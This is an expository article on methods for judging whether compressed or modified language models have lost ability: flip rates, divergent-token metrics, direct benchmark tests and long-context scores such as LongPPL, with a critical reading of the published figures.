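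Two models with equal accuracy can differ widely in which questions they answer correctly. *The Illusion of Equivalency* measures "correctness agreement", the share of questions that both models answer correctly. If both have accuracy α, this share can be anything from 2α − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to α. Two models with 60% accuracy could both be right on 60% of the questions, with no flips, or on only 20%, with flips on 80%.

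The paper's measurements are less convincing than this proof. The paper reports a 31.8% flip rate for Mistral 7B on ARC, a set of science questions, but that figure includes questions that both models got wrong. Its accuracy figures imply a rate of 15.4%. Even this may be too high, because the researchers appear to have scored the original and quantized models differently. They report that 8-bit quantization raised Mistral's perplexity by 26%, whereas the llama.cpp developers measured a rise of 0.04% for Llama 3 8B.

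### Where generated text diverges

When a model generates text, a single changed token can alter everything after it. *Divergent Token Metrics* (Deiseroth, Meuer and colleagues, 2023) proposes measuring how soon this happens. The original model continues a prompt by always choosing its most likely token. The modified model then processes that continuation in one pass, and the evaluator checks where the modified model would have chosen a different token. The "first divergent token" metric is the number of tokens before the first difference. The "share of divergent tokens", despite its name, is a count of all the differences. "Divergent perplexity" is the modified model's perplexity on the original's continuation.

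Divergent perplexity limits how many tokens in a continuation can differ from the modified model's first choice. Each such token has a probability of at most one half, so its NLL is at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A continuation of N tokens can therefore contain at most N × ln(divergent perplexity) / ln 2 differences. With a divergent perplexity of 1.05 and 100 tokens, the maximum is seven.

Deiseroth and colleagues prove that two models can have almost the same perplexity and still rank different tokens first at every position. In their proof, the original model's top two tokens are almost tied everywhere, and a tiny change reverses their order. The KL divergence between the two models would also be close to zero, so the proof is an equally strong objection to KL divergence.

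They also tested whether the metrics could detect very small changes by removing 0.1% of the weights from each component of a model, choosing either the smallest weights or random ones. The first divergent token distinguished the two cases, while perplexity did no better than guessing. They then used several metrics to decide which parts of Llama 2 7B to quantize.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Metric used to choose the parts | Perplexity | Tokens before first difference | Benchmark mean |
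|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 5.472 | – | 50.79 |
| 150 parts at 8 bits | Divergent perplexity | 5.490 | 54.1 | 50.75 |
| 150 parts at 8 bits | First divergent token | 5.489 | 71.7 | 50.75 |
| 16 parts at 4 bits | Perplexity | 5.511 | 45.0 | 49.91 |
| 16 parts at 4 bits | Divergent perplexity | 5.476 | 137.0 | 50.02 |
| 16 parts at 4 bits | First divergent token | 5.475 | 205.0 | 50.13 |

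The two 8-bit versions have nearly the same perplexity, but one matches the original model's output for a third longer before diverging. This comparison favors that version, because Deiseroth and colleagues chose its parts to delay the first difference. Its average benchmark score is no higher than the other's, so the results do not show that staying closer to the original produced better answers.

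### Evidence that distance affects quality

Dutta and colleagues looked for such an effect with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that call for written answers. GPT-4 graded the answers out of ten. The table compares Llama 2 70B's scores with its results on MMLU.

| Version of Llama 2 70B | Change in MMLU accuracy (points) | MMLU flips | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 7.43 |
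| GPTQ, 8-bit weights | −0.01 | 0.26% | 7.23 |
| LLM.int8(), 8-bit | −0.55 | 3.32% | 7.06 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | −0.24 | 3.73% | 7.00 |
| AWQ, 4-bit weights | −0.76 | 4.05% | 6.94 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit weights | −0.45 | 4.26% | 6.80 |
| Bitsandbytes, 4-bit | −0.78 | 5.65% | 7.02 |

Apart from the last row, the MT-Bench score falls as flips increase. The losses were larger on the second part of each question, where the 4-bit GPTQ version scored 6.39 and the original 7.35. Dutta and colleagues also read the answers of the original and two quantized versions, and found that the 4-bit model often ignored instructions. For example, when asked to start every sentence with an A, it capitalized the second word of each sentence instead.

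This evidence is suggestive, but the MT-Bench scores are noisy. The 8-bit GPTQ version lost 0.2 points despite having almost no flips. For Llama 2 13B, the two versions with the most flips had the highest MT-Bench scores, and one scored 0.35 points above the original. Dutta and colleagues attribute such gains to noise in GPT-4's grading, but the same noise could explain much of the 70B model's loss. All six quantized versions of the 70B model scored below the original, but one unusually high score for the original would have made all six look worse. Dutta and colleagues also acknowledge that their reading of the answers was subjective and that flips are only a warning and may not lead to visibly worse results.

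### Distance is not damage

The main objection to distance metrics is that a model can change many of its outputs without becoming worse. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) provides a clear example. Kaya gave three small chat models 562 harmful requests, along with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, which the models had to continue. Another model judged whether the full reply complied with the request.

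Kaya compared each original model with an 8-bit version of it. Likelihood was almost unchanged, even though Kaya measured it on the original's own replies to harmless prompts, a method similar to divergent perplexity.

| Model | Change in NLL (nats per token) | Identical replies | Changed labels (churn) | Change in harmful-reply rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.000 | 8% | 9.6% | +0.7 |
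| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.000 | 35% | 10.1% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.002 | 7% | 3.0% | −1.2 |

Most replies changed, and so did 3% to 10% of the judge's labels, but the overall rate of harmful replies stayed about the same. The confidence intervals for all three changes in the rate include zero. Running the original weights again reproduced the text exactly in the two models Kaya checked, so the software did not cause the differences. According to Kaya, many of these replies were close to the boundary between complying and refusing, and a slight change in the weights altered an early token, which changed the rest of the reply.

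Churn (the share of prompts whose label changes) can be even higher without any change to the weights. When the original models chose tokens at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots usually do, two runs of Qwen2.5-3B received different labels on 15.1% of prompts, and two runs of Llama-3.2-3B did on 18.9%. A gate that allowed only 10% churn could therefore reject an unmodified model.

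### Comparing with a null build

Advocates of distance metrics can answer this objection by adding a null build, which is a nearly lossless copy of the original model, such as an 8-bit version. Its churn shows roughly how many label changes to expect from an unimportant modification. The evaluator runs the original, the null build and the modified model on the same prompts, then checks whether the modified model's labels have changed more often in one direction than in the other.

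If a modification has no net effect, each changed label is equally likely to go either way. The difference between the number of changes in each direction then has a standard deviation equal to the square root of the total number of changes. For the 8-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B, Kaya's percentages imply that about 54 labels changed, 29 towards a harmful reply and 25 away from it. The difference of four is well within the standard deviation of about seven. The 4-bit build changed 68 labels towards a harmful reply and 33 away from it, a difference of 35 with a standard deviation of about ten, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

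A null build also needs checking, because it may behave differently from the original. In a different test, an 8-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B made with llama.cpp complied with harmful requests 2.8 points less often than its original. The difference was no longer statistically significant after Kaya corrected for the number of comparisons, but an evaluator who used only that build as a null might have mistaken a real shift for normal variation.

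Failing to find a shift also does not prove two models equivalent, because a small test can miss a large change. Singh recommends choosing the largest acceptable difference in advance and approving the model only if the 90% confidence interval for the shift lies entirely within that margin. With a margin of two points, 69% of the older comparisons in Singh's collection and 78% of the newer ones were inconclusive, meaning they neither established equivalence nor detected a difference.

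Testing for a shift requires labels such as right or wrong, or complied or refused, so the evaluator must first decide which behaviours matter. KL divergence doesn't require that choice, but it measures only the size of a change, not its direction. When Kaya altered the weights at random by as much as 4-bit rounding does, some of the altered models refused more often and others less. A large KL divergence is therefore a reason to test a compressed model further, but not enough by itself to reject it. After fine-tuning, a large divergence may only mean that the training changed the model as intended.

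## The case for testing each capability directly

Perplexity and mean KL divergence are averages over a text, so neither shows which ability a model has lost. Some researchers conclude that evaluators should test each ability directly. The evaluators would give the original and the compressed model the same factual questions, calculations and instructions, and compare their scores on each kind of task.

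### Knowledge and retrieval

Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023) made an early and influential case for this view in *Compressing LLMs*. They combined existing datasets into a benchmark called LLM-KICK and used it to test Vicuna, a family of chatbots fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA models. They quantized the models with GPTQ and pruned them with SparseGPT, Wanda and a simple method that deletes the smallest weights. They counted a compressed model as matching the original on a task if its score fell by no more than 5%.

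The table shows roughly what share of the weights pruning could set to zero (the sparsity) before the models stopped matching the original.

| Task | Highest matching sparsity |
|---|---|
| Answer trivia questions from memory | 20–25% |
| Follow instructions and answer open-ended questions | 25% |
| Find answers in supplied documents (7B model) | 40% |
| Find answers in supplied documents (13B model) | 50% |

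Pruned models also summarized news stories well, although their summaries of longer stories suffered more. Pruning probably harms retrieval and summarization less than trivia because their prompts supply the facts, while trivia questions require facts stored in the weights. A company that uses a model to search its own documents could therefore prune about twice as much as one that relies on the model's memory, and no single perplexity threshold would suit both.

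Jaiswal and colleagues also argue that perplexity barely reflected this damage, because it showed no significant change up to 45–60% sparsity. That conclusion depends on what counts as significant. In later measurements of Llama 2 7B, a closely related model, perplexity rose by about 41% when SparseGPT or Wanda removed half the weights. A gate with a 1% or 5% tolerance would reject such a model. LLM-KICK is therefore better evidence that perplexity fails to identify the lost ability than that heavily pruned models would pass a strict gate.

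Its 8-bit models lost 8–10% of their score on trivia questions, which is also hard to reconcile with Dutta and colleagues' finding that 8-bit GPTQ changed almost no answers on their tests. The loss might be due to a fault in the early software or to the greater difficulty of answering without a list of options.

### Facts, reasoning and instructions

*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) seems to contradict LLM-KICK, because it found that factual knowledge survived compression best. It tested seven compression techniques on more than 40 datasets, mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The techniques included distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, as well as pruning and quantization. The table shows the percentage of the original Llama model's score that each version kept.

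| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Knowledge | Multilingual and cultural | Reasoning | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 50% sparsity | 83.7 | 68.2 | 40.2 | 73.0 |
| SparseGPT, 50% sparsity | 85.5 | 73.5 | 47.5 | 88.3 |
| Minitron-Width, pruned and distilled | 95.1 | 65.3 | 61.4 | 44.7 |
| AWQ, 4-bit weights | 99.8 | 96.5 | 87.4 | 100.0 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit weights | 99.9 | 90.1 | 81.2 | 89.4 |

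Qwen2.5-7B lost less. With GPTQ it kept 99.1% of its reasoning score, and with Wanda 79.2%.

The knowledge scores overstate how much knowledge the pruned models retain, because all the tests are multiple-choice and the scores do not correct for guessing. Pruning with Wanda lowered Llama's MMLU accuracy from 61.4% to 40.6%, which counts as keeping 66% of the original score. But guessing alone would give 25%, and the model kept only 43% of its original margin above that level. Half of the knowledge tests also measure common sense more than facts.

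This largely resolves the conflict with LLM-KICK, which required models to produce facts without a list of options. Jaiswal and colleagues themselves saw a smaller decline on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, than on trivia questions, so a pruned model may still be able to select an answer that it can no longer produce.

Guessing inflates the reasoning scores too. The Wanda model scored 23.3% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. That is slightly worse than chance, but it counts as keeping 70% of the original model's accuracy. On GSM8K and MATH-500, two mathematics tests where guessing rarely helps, the Wanda model kept only a quarter of the original's accuracy. Reasoning therefore suffered more than knowledge. The evidence is also strong for quantization, since 4-bit GPTQ left Llama's MMLU score unchanged but lowered its MATH-500 score from 30.2% to 19.8%.

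The other two columns need more caution. Half of the multilingual score comes from BBQ, a test of social bias. Global-MMLU-Lite, a set of exam questions in many languages, gives a clearer comparison. The Wanda model kept 84% of its accuracy in English, 75% across ten widely used languages including English, and 67% across five less widely used ones. The GPTQ model kept 90%, 87% and 92%, so quantization did not clearly favour English.

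The instruction-following score comes from a single test of 300 prompts. GPTQ's apparent loss of 11% is a difference of nine prompts and could be noise, since the 95% interval for the share of the original score it kept runs from 66% to 113%. Minitron-Width's loss is too large to be noise.

Von Rad and colleagues also measured perplexity, which did not track GSM8K accuracy for Qwen3-32B. Removing half the model's weights with SparseGPT raised perplexity from 7.02 to 7.91 and cut accuracy from 71.7% to 0.8%. Wanda raised perplexity further, to 8.69, but left accuracy at 72.6%. The original 32B model scored well below the 14B model's 89.3%, so the scoring may have missed some correct answers. Even if the SparseGPT model failed only to give its answers in a usable form, users would still want to know about that failure, and they could not detect it from perplexity.

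The study also covers truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics, using 30 datasets. Across 17 combinations of model and method, the share of performance kept had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.90 with the truthfulness, robustness and ethics scores. It had no significant correlation with safety (−0.04), privacy (0.33) or fairness (0.36). With only 17 combinations, a correlation of 0.36 is compatible with true values from about −0.15 to 0.7, so performance and fairness may still be related. But these results don't justify inferring safety from good benchmark scores. For example, the GPTQ version of Llama kept 99.9% of its knowledge score but 84% of its safety score.

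### Financial questions

*Damage Predicts Recovery* tested six compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B on financial tasks, which allows a closer comparison between perplexity and particular abilities. Some tasks involved classification, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. The others, which the study groups as numerical questions, mostly required calculations from company reports and tables. The rises in perplexity below are calculated from the published figures, and the losses are in percentage points.

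| Method | WikiText perplexity | Rise | Classification loss | Numerical loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.22 | – | – | – |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 7.33 | 1.5% | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 7.49 | 3.7% | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 7.62 | 5.5% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Simple rounding, 4-bit | 7.96 | 10% | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| SparseGPT, 50% sparsity | 9.57 | 33% | 13.6 | 18.3 |
| Wanda, 50% sparsity | 18.17 | 152% | 18.9 | 40.8 |

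Perplexity ranks these methods correctly for classification but wrongly ranks GPTQ above AWQ for numerical questions, where GPTQ lost three times as much accuracy. GPTQ would still pass a perplexity test with a 5% tolerance, while AWQ would fail.

Still, perplexity correctly orders 13 of the 15 possible pairs for numerical questions. One of the two misordered pairs, GPTQ and simple rounding, differs by only 0.4 points, so the argument against ranking by perplexity rests mainly on the other pair, GPTQ and AWQ. The difference between GPTQ and AWQ is unlikely to be noise, because GPTQ trailed by 8.9 points on one test with 1,147 questions.

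The pruned models also failed in a way that perplexity cannot directly measure. The original models reached the 2,048-token limit on fewer than 4% of questions, but the most damaged model reached it on about 45%, repeating itself or straying from the problem without giving a final answer. Perplexity is scored on fixed text, so it doesn't test whether a model can end its own answer.

Knowing which ability has suffered can help engineers repair it. Pruning methods decide which weights matter by using a small sample of text, usually Wikipedia articles or web pages. Replacing Wikipedia with financial examples recovered 8.6 of the 18.3 points lost on numerical questions after pruning with SparseGPT. Switching to web pages, another general sample, brought no consistent gain.

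However, the results for one model did not predict those for another. Before pruning, Qwen3-8B scored 74.7% on the numerical questions, close to the 77.3% of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. Pruning with SparseGPT lowered Qwen's score by 21.5 points and Llama's by only 5.3. An evaluator would need to repeat the tests for every new model.

### Instruction following in larger models

*Exploring the Trade-Offs* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) covered 12 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, four quantization methods and 13 datasets. Its clearest example of a hidden loss is Llama 3.1 405B, quantized to 4 bits with AWQ. The model's average on six older benchmarks rose by 0.3 points, but its score on IFEval, which checks whether replies follow explicit instructions, fell from 76.2 to 47.5.

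Lee and colleagues did not measure the original 405B model because the tests took too long, so its score may come from a different set-up. But their 8-bit floating-point and 4-bit GPTQ versions scored 72.4 and 72.9, about 25 points above the AWQ version. AWQ lowered the 70B model's score by only 0.3 points, so the 405B AWQ build was probably faulty. An approval test should catch faulty builds, and the six older benchmarks would have missed this one.

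Lee and colleagues also conclude that quantized models struggle to avoid hallucination, meaning false statements presented as fact. They cite a 4-bit Llama 2 13B that scored lower than the original 7B model on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. But the original 13B model also scored lower than the 7B model, at 43.95 against 45.32. Quantization lowered the 13B score by another 0.3 points with AWQ and 2.2 with GPTQ. The evidence on instruction following is better, because the original 13B model scored higher than the 7B model on IFEval, while both quantized 13B versions scored lower than the 7B model.

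### The costs of direct tests

Direct tests need many questions to detect small losses. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, give a formula for the smallest loss that a test can reliably detect:

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(ρ / m)

Here m is the number of questions, and ρ is the share that exactly one of the two models answers correctly. The constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. If ρ is 10%, a test with 100 questions can reliably detect a loss of 8.9 points, and one with 500 questions can detect a loss of 4.0 points. Detecting a one-point loss would take about 7,800 questions for each ability.

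Prompt wording also affects scores. Zhuang and colleagues found that changing the prompt template moved MMLU scores by 2 to 10 points, more than 4-bit quantization did in most cases. They used only 50 questions per template, so some of that movement may be noise, but an evaluator should still give both models identical prompts.

Even an unmodified model does not always give the same answers. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) reran Llama 3.1 8B on the same or different hardware and software, and 1.3% to 2.8% of its answers flipped between right and wrong. Their test, like the one described for null builds, checks whether answers that became wrong outnumber those that became right by more than chance would explain. Two 8-bit versions had similar flip rates but differed in accuracy. The version with quantized weights flipped on 8.7% of questions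 and lost no accuracy, while a version that kept the original weights but quantized the KV cache and the calculations that use it flipped on 9.0% and lost 0.8 points. With about 20,000 questions, the test detected a loss of 0.3 points in a 70B model.

Evaluators who test many versions of one model can avoid some of this work. Kübler and colleagues ran the original model ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. It got 5,604 of the questions either right every time or wrong every time. The remaining questions, just over half the test, included 86% to 89% of the flips that two quantized versions produced.

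Another weakness of public benchmarks is that their questions may appear in a model's training data. A reasoning test can then become partly a memory test, and compression may affect reasoning and memory differently. Developers of compression methods also check their work on the same few benchmarks. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that knowledge scores may drop so little after compression because researchers have in effect selected methods that preserve them.

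Written answers also need grading. *Damage Predicts Recovery* used a language model as the judge, which agreed with about 91% of 504 human labels. A second judge gave scores 4 to 15 points higher, but the study's main comparisons held with either judge. Other judges were less reliable. The classifier that von Rad and colleagues used for safety tests agreed with a human on only eight of 13 replies to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). In Lee and colleagues' evaluation, GPT-4 marked a wrong answer as correct, an error that helped quantized models appear better at reasoning.

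The hardest problem is that a test suite covers only the abilities somebody thought to include. Even the 40 datasets in *UNICOMP* don't test code generation. Perplexity and KL divergence avoid this problem.

### Testing for the intended use

Supporters of direct testing can reply that most users need only a few abilities. *FN-Prune* (2026), which introduces a method for removing expert subnetworks, recommends testing compressed models on their intended tasks before deployment. *Damage Predicts Recovery* gives similar advice and adds that evaluators should report calculation and classification scores separately, so that a good score cannot hide a bad one.

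A company could test a modified model on a few hundred questions from its own work. It may already know the right answers, and if it has kept the questions private, they are unlikely to be in the training data. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) took a similar approach, testing compressed models on multilingual production tasks. It also found that small net changes in score hid many answers that had flipped between right and wrong.

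A suite of this size can detect the larger losses described above. By Zhuang and colleagues' formula, about 70 questions would be enough to detect the 18-point numerical loss from SparseGPT, even if 30% of answers flipped. Detecting GPTQ's 5.5-point loss would take about 520 questions if 20% flipped. The suite could not detect a one-point loss, but many users could accept a loss that small in return for a model that needs a quarter of the memory.

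This reply works less well for people who publish compressed models for anyone to download. They cannot know whether a user will ask for trivia, tax calculations or summaries in Bengali, so they need broader tests. Users still need to check the model on their own tasks.

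## Long contexts and the case for scoring only the tokens that matter

A suite of direct tests needs many questions, and someone has to choose which abilities to test. Some researchers would rather fix perplexity. They think log-probabilities on ordinary text are a good measure, but that averaging over all tokens hides the damage. Their main evidence comes from long inputs. Predicting the name of a minor character who returns at the end of a novel may require the first chapter, but most other words can be predicted from nearby sentences. A model could therefore lose the ability to use distant text and still predict most tokens well.

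### How little perplexity depends on distant text

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, measured how much perplexity falls when a model can use more of the preceding text. They tested three models with context windows of at least 100,000 tokens on six books, limiting the context to between 2,000 and 64,000 tokens. The table, calculated from their published averages, shows how much higher perplexity was with shorter contexts than with 64,000 tokens.

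| Model | Last 32,000 tokens | Last 16,000 | Last 8,000 | Last 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-200K | 0.9% | 2.2% | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| YaRN-7B-128K | 0.8% | 2.1% | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| LongLoRA-7B-100K | 0.9% | 2.5% | 4.7% | 11.4% |

A model that could no longer use text more than 32,000 tokens back would pass a perplexity test with a 1% tolerance, provided its other predictions were unharmed. With a 5% tolerance, a model that could no longer use text more than 8,000 tokens back would also pass. Both results assume that the evaluator scores the model with a 64,000-token context. An evaluator who cuts WikiText-2 into windows of 512 or 2,048 tokens cannot detect such a loss, because the windows are too short to include text that far back.

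### Early evidence from context extension

Researchers first encountered this problem when extending models to inputs longer than those used in training. *Giraffe* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of doing this with LLaMA-13B, which Meta trained on inputs of 2,048 tokens. The model encodes a token's position by rotating parts of its internal vectors at different speeds. Linear scaling divides every position number by a constant, so that a long text fits into the range used in training. The "truncated basis" instead stops the slowest parts from rotating.

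Pal and colleagues measured perplexity on the last 256 tokens of each input. They also asked the models to find one value in a long list of labelled lines and to answer questions about Wikipedia articles. They had changed the relevant numbers in the articles so that a model could not answer from memory.

| Method | Perplexity at 4k tokens | Perplexity at 8k | Lines found at 4,200 tokens | Lines found at 7,100 | Altered articles at 7,500 |
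|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear scaling, factor 4 | 3.66 | 3.79 | 56% | 36% | 62% |
| Linear scaling, factor 16 | 3.66 | 3.97 | 56% | 40% | 70% |
| Truncated basis | 3.46 | 3.78 | 18% | 4% | 46% |

The truncated basis had the lowest perplexity at both lengths and by far the worst retrieval. Its perplexity was already lower at 512 tokens, at 3.79 against about 4.06 for the others, so its advantage had little to do with long contexts. Comparing each model with itself across lengths is more informative. Going from 512 to 8,000 tokens lowered perplexity by 7% and 2% for the two linear methods, but by only 0.3% for the truncated basis. Comparing absolute scores was therefore partly responsible for the wrong ranking.

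Perplexity did detect complete failure. At 16,000 tokens, perplexity rose above 14,000 for both the truncated basis and linear scaling with a factor of 4, and neither model could find a single line.

Hu, Huang and colleagues had earlier tested the same three long-context models on 50 books, with inputs of 76,000 tokens (*Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?*, 2024). They also gave each model 3,200 sentences naming people's cats and asked for the name of one cat. The values they label "PPL" are average negative log-likelihoods, so the table gives their exponentials, which are the perplexities.

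| Model | Perplexity | NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | Cat names found |
|---|---|---|---|
| YaRN-7B-128K | 6.5 | 16.8 | 6.5% |
| LongLoRA-7B-100K | 7.4 | 18.4 | 48.5% |
| Yi-6B-200K | 7.9 | 14.5 | 38.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, last 4,000 tokens only | 6.9 | – | – |

YaRN had the best perplexity but almost never found the right cat in the retrieval test. Llama 2, which cannot read more than 4,096 tokens at once, had better perplexity than two of the three long-context models. Three models are too few to support the paper's conclusion that perplexity and long-text ability are unrelated, and Yi uses a different tokenizer, so its perplexity is not strictly comparable with the others. However, YaRN and LongLoRA are both versions of Llama 2 7B, and the gap between their retrieval results over 200 trials is too large to be noise.

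In a more recent example involving arithmetic, *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) applied linear scaling to Llama 2 7B and reduced its perplexity on inputs of 16,384 tokens from more than 100 to 15.4. On the answer digits alone, perplexity was about 16, which is worse than the 10 that guessing evenly among the ten digits would have given.

*A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs* (2024), however, found that perplexity generally did track performance on long tasks, at least for methods that let every token attend to all earlier ones. It suggests that earlier studies missed the relationship because they lacked controls and used noisy data. For methods that approximate attention by skipping some tokens, it recommends checking task performance at several lengths as well as perplexity.

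Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, provide evidence against that explanation. They trained 26 models of about 7 billion parameters on the same data with the same tokenizer, varying only details of the architecture and training set-up, and then extended them all in the same way. Scores on HELMET, a set of long-context tasks, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4 with inputs of 32,000 tokens. The loss at the end of the extension training accounted for only 6% of that variation. Perplexity before the extension accounted for 39% when measured on WikiText, the most predictive of 11 kinds of text, and between 1% and 20% on code and academic writing.

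### LongPPL

In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed scoring only the tokens that depend on distant text. They began with LongEval, a test in which the model has to find a value in a long list of lines. The standard reply contains wording that follows directly from the question, and then the value. As the list grew longer, perplexity on the value closely tracked accuracy, but perplexity on the surrounding words hardly did.

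Ordinary text has no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues use a strong long-context model to find similar tokens. This selector predicts every token twice, first from all the preceding text and then from only the last 4,096 tokens. The long-short difference (LSD) is the gain in log-probability from the distant text:

LSD(xᵢ) = ln p₀(xᵢ | all earlier tokens) − ln p₀(xᵢ | last 4,096 tokens)

Here p₀ is the selector's probability. A token counts as a key token if it meets two conditions:

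- Its LSD is above 2, which means that the distant text makes it at least 7.4 times as probable.
- Its log-probability with the full text is above −2, which means a probability of at least 13.5%. This removes tokens that remain hard to predict even with all the information.

The following tokens, with invented probabilities, illustrate the rule.

| Token | Probability from nearby text | Probability from full text | LSD | Key token? |
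|---|---|---|---|---|
| A name last mentioned 20,000 tokens ago | 0.02 | 0.40 | 3.0 | Yes |
| "of" in a common phrase | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.01 | No, nearby text is enough |
| An unusual verb | 0.001 | 0.02 | 3.0 | No, still improbable |

On LongEval, the first condition alone separated answer tokens from the rest with 85.6% accuracy, and both together reached 98.2%. The model under test then predicts the whole text, and the evaluator averages its NLL over the set K of key tokens:

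LongPPL = exp( −(1/|K|) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | all earlier tokens), summed over the tokens in K )

Fang and colleagues calculated this score for several long-context models on 50 US government reports of up to 32,000 tokens and compared it with accuracy on three benchmarks. A useful score should correlate with accuracy at close to −1, because lower perplexity should go with higher accuracy. The "soft" version in the table keeps every token but gives more weight to those that distant text makes easier to predict.

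| Score | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL, soft version | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

RULER tests whether a model can find facts, known as needles, hidden in long passages. For these results, Qwen2-72B-Instruct selected the tokens to score, but the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B worked just as well, so the method can be run with less compute. A model could not select the tokens for its own evaluation, because the resulting scores no longer distinguished strong long-context models from weak ones.

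An evaluator who uses LongPPL to approve modified models should use a third model to select the key tokens, then score both the original and the modified model on those tokens. Selecting them with the original model would pick out tokens to which that model happened to give a high probability, and almost any change to its weights would then appear harmful.

As with ordinary perplexity, results across different models are weak evidence about slightly damaged copies of one model. Bertsch and colleagues' matched models are a stricter test, and LongPPL did well on it. Its correlation with HELMET at 32,000 tokens, calculated from the scores they list for each model, is about −0.81, so it accounts for roughly 65% of the variation in HELMET scores. It still ranked some models wrongly. For example, the model with the third-highest HELMET score had a slightly worse LongPPL than the average model.

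*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) applied the same thresholds to 10,000 government reports and found that only 1.42% of tokens qualified as key tokens. If compression made each of these ten times less probable and left the other tokens unchanged, ordinary perplexity would rise by only 3.3%. The number of key tokens per document ranged from 6 to 7,127, which can make LongPPL unreliable on a small sample. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) skips documents with fewer than ten key tokens because their scores were sometimes extreme.

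### Do only a few tokens need distant text?

Hu and colleagues' results on the six books seem to contradict the idea that distant text matters for only a few tokens. Doubling the context from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens made 53% to 55% of all tokens more probable, and doubling it from 32,000 to 64,000 still did so for 40% to 45%. Nouns and adjectives gained most, as did the first token of a word and phrases that had already appeared in the added text.

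But the added text also made 44% to 45% of tokens less probable in the first case and 35% to 42% in the second. Most of these changes must have been small or have offset each other, since the last doubling lowered the average NLL by less than 0.01 nats. The two findings are compatible because distant text slightly changes the probability of nearly every token and greatly raises it for a few.

A rough calculation suggests that the key tokens and the rest both matter. Each key token gains more than 2 nats by definition, so the key tokens, at 1.42% of the total, add at least 0.028 nats to the average gain. That is about half of what the three models gained on the books when their context grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, although the texts and models differ. LongPPL leaves out any gain from small improvements spread over many tokens.

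Some of those small improvements may not reflect better understanding. Hu and colleagues also found that models became more confident as the context grew, whether or not their top prediction was right, and suggest this partly explains why perplexity keeps falling.

LongPPL is also a specialised measure, because it selects tokens that depend on distant text. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, looked for a score that would predict which style of worked solution best teaches a model to solve arithmetic problems. Plain perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the results. LongPPL could not have replaced it, because every style averaged fewer than 900 tokens per solution, and a text shorter than 4,096 tokens has no key tokens under the standard settings. An evaluator could, in principle, choose different key tokens for each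 skill. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026), which scores pivotal words in this way, warns that the method may not apply to skills whose pivotal tokens nobody can identify.

### A theorem about copying

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved that a low average can always hide an error if the input is long enough. They consider a simple task, in which a model reads a string of zeros and ones, then a stop symbol, and has to repeat the string exactly. The proof rests on the following assumptions:

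- The model is a decoder-only Transformer, the usual design for language models, and its position signals stay within a bounded range. Most common designs meet this condition.
- The model always outputs its most probable symbol.
- No probability falls below some tiny positive number, so that the NLL of a single symbol cannot be infinite.
- There is an infinite string α such that the model correctly copies its first N symbols, for every N, and gives each correct symbol a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is less than one half.

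Under these assumptions, for any ε above zero and every sufficiently large N, there is another string β of length N that the model copies incorrectly, even though its log-perplexity (average NLL) on β is below −ln(1 − γ) + ε. If the model is completely certain when it copies α, then γ is zero and its log-perplexity on these miscopied strings approaches zero as N grows.

The proof uses a continuity result from Pasten and colleagues (2025). Attention combines information from all earlier positions in a weighted average. If the position signals are bounded, no single position can keep a large weight as the input grows, so changing one symbol in a very long string barely changes the model's output probabilities. Let α be a string of zeros, and let β be the same string with a one at the end. If the strings are long enough, the model's probabilities on the two prompts are almost identical. The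 model confidently copies the zeros of α, so it also outputs a zero at the end of β, where the correct symbol is a one.

This error has a large NLL, but averaging divides it by N. Suppose N is 10,000, and the model gives each zero a probability of 0.9999 and the final symbol a probability of one in a million. The error contributes 13.8 nats, or 0.0014 after averaging, and perplexity is 1.0015. With 100 symbols, the same error would raise perplexity to 1.15.

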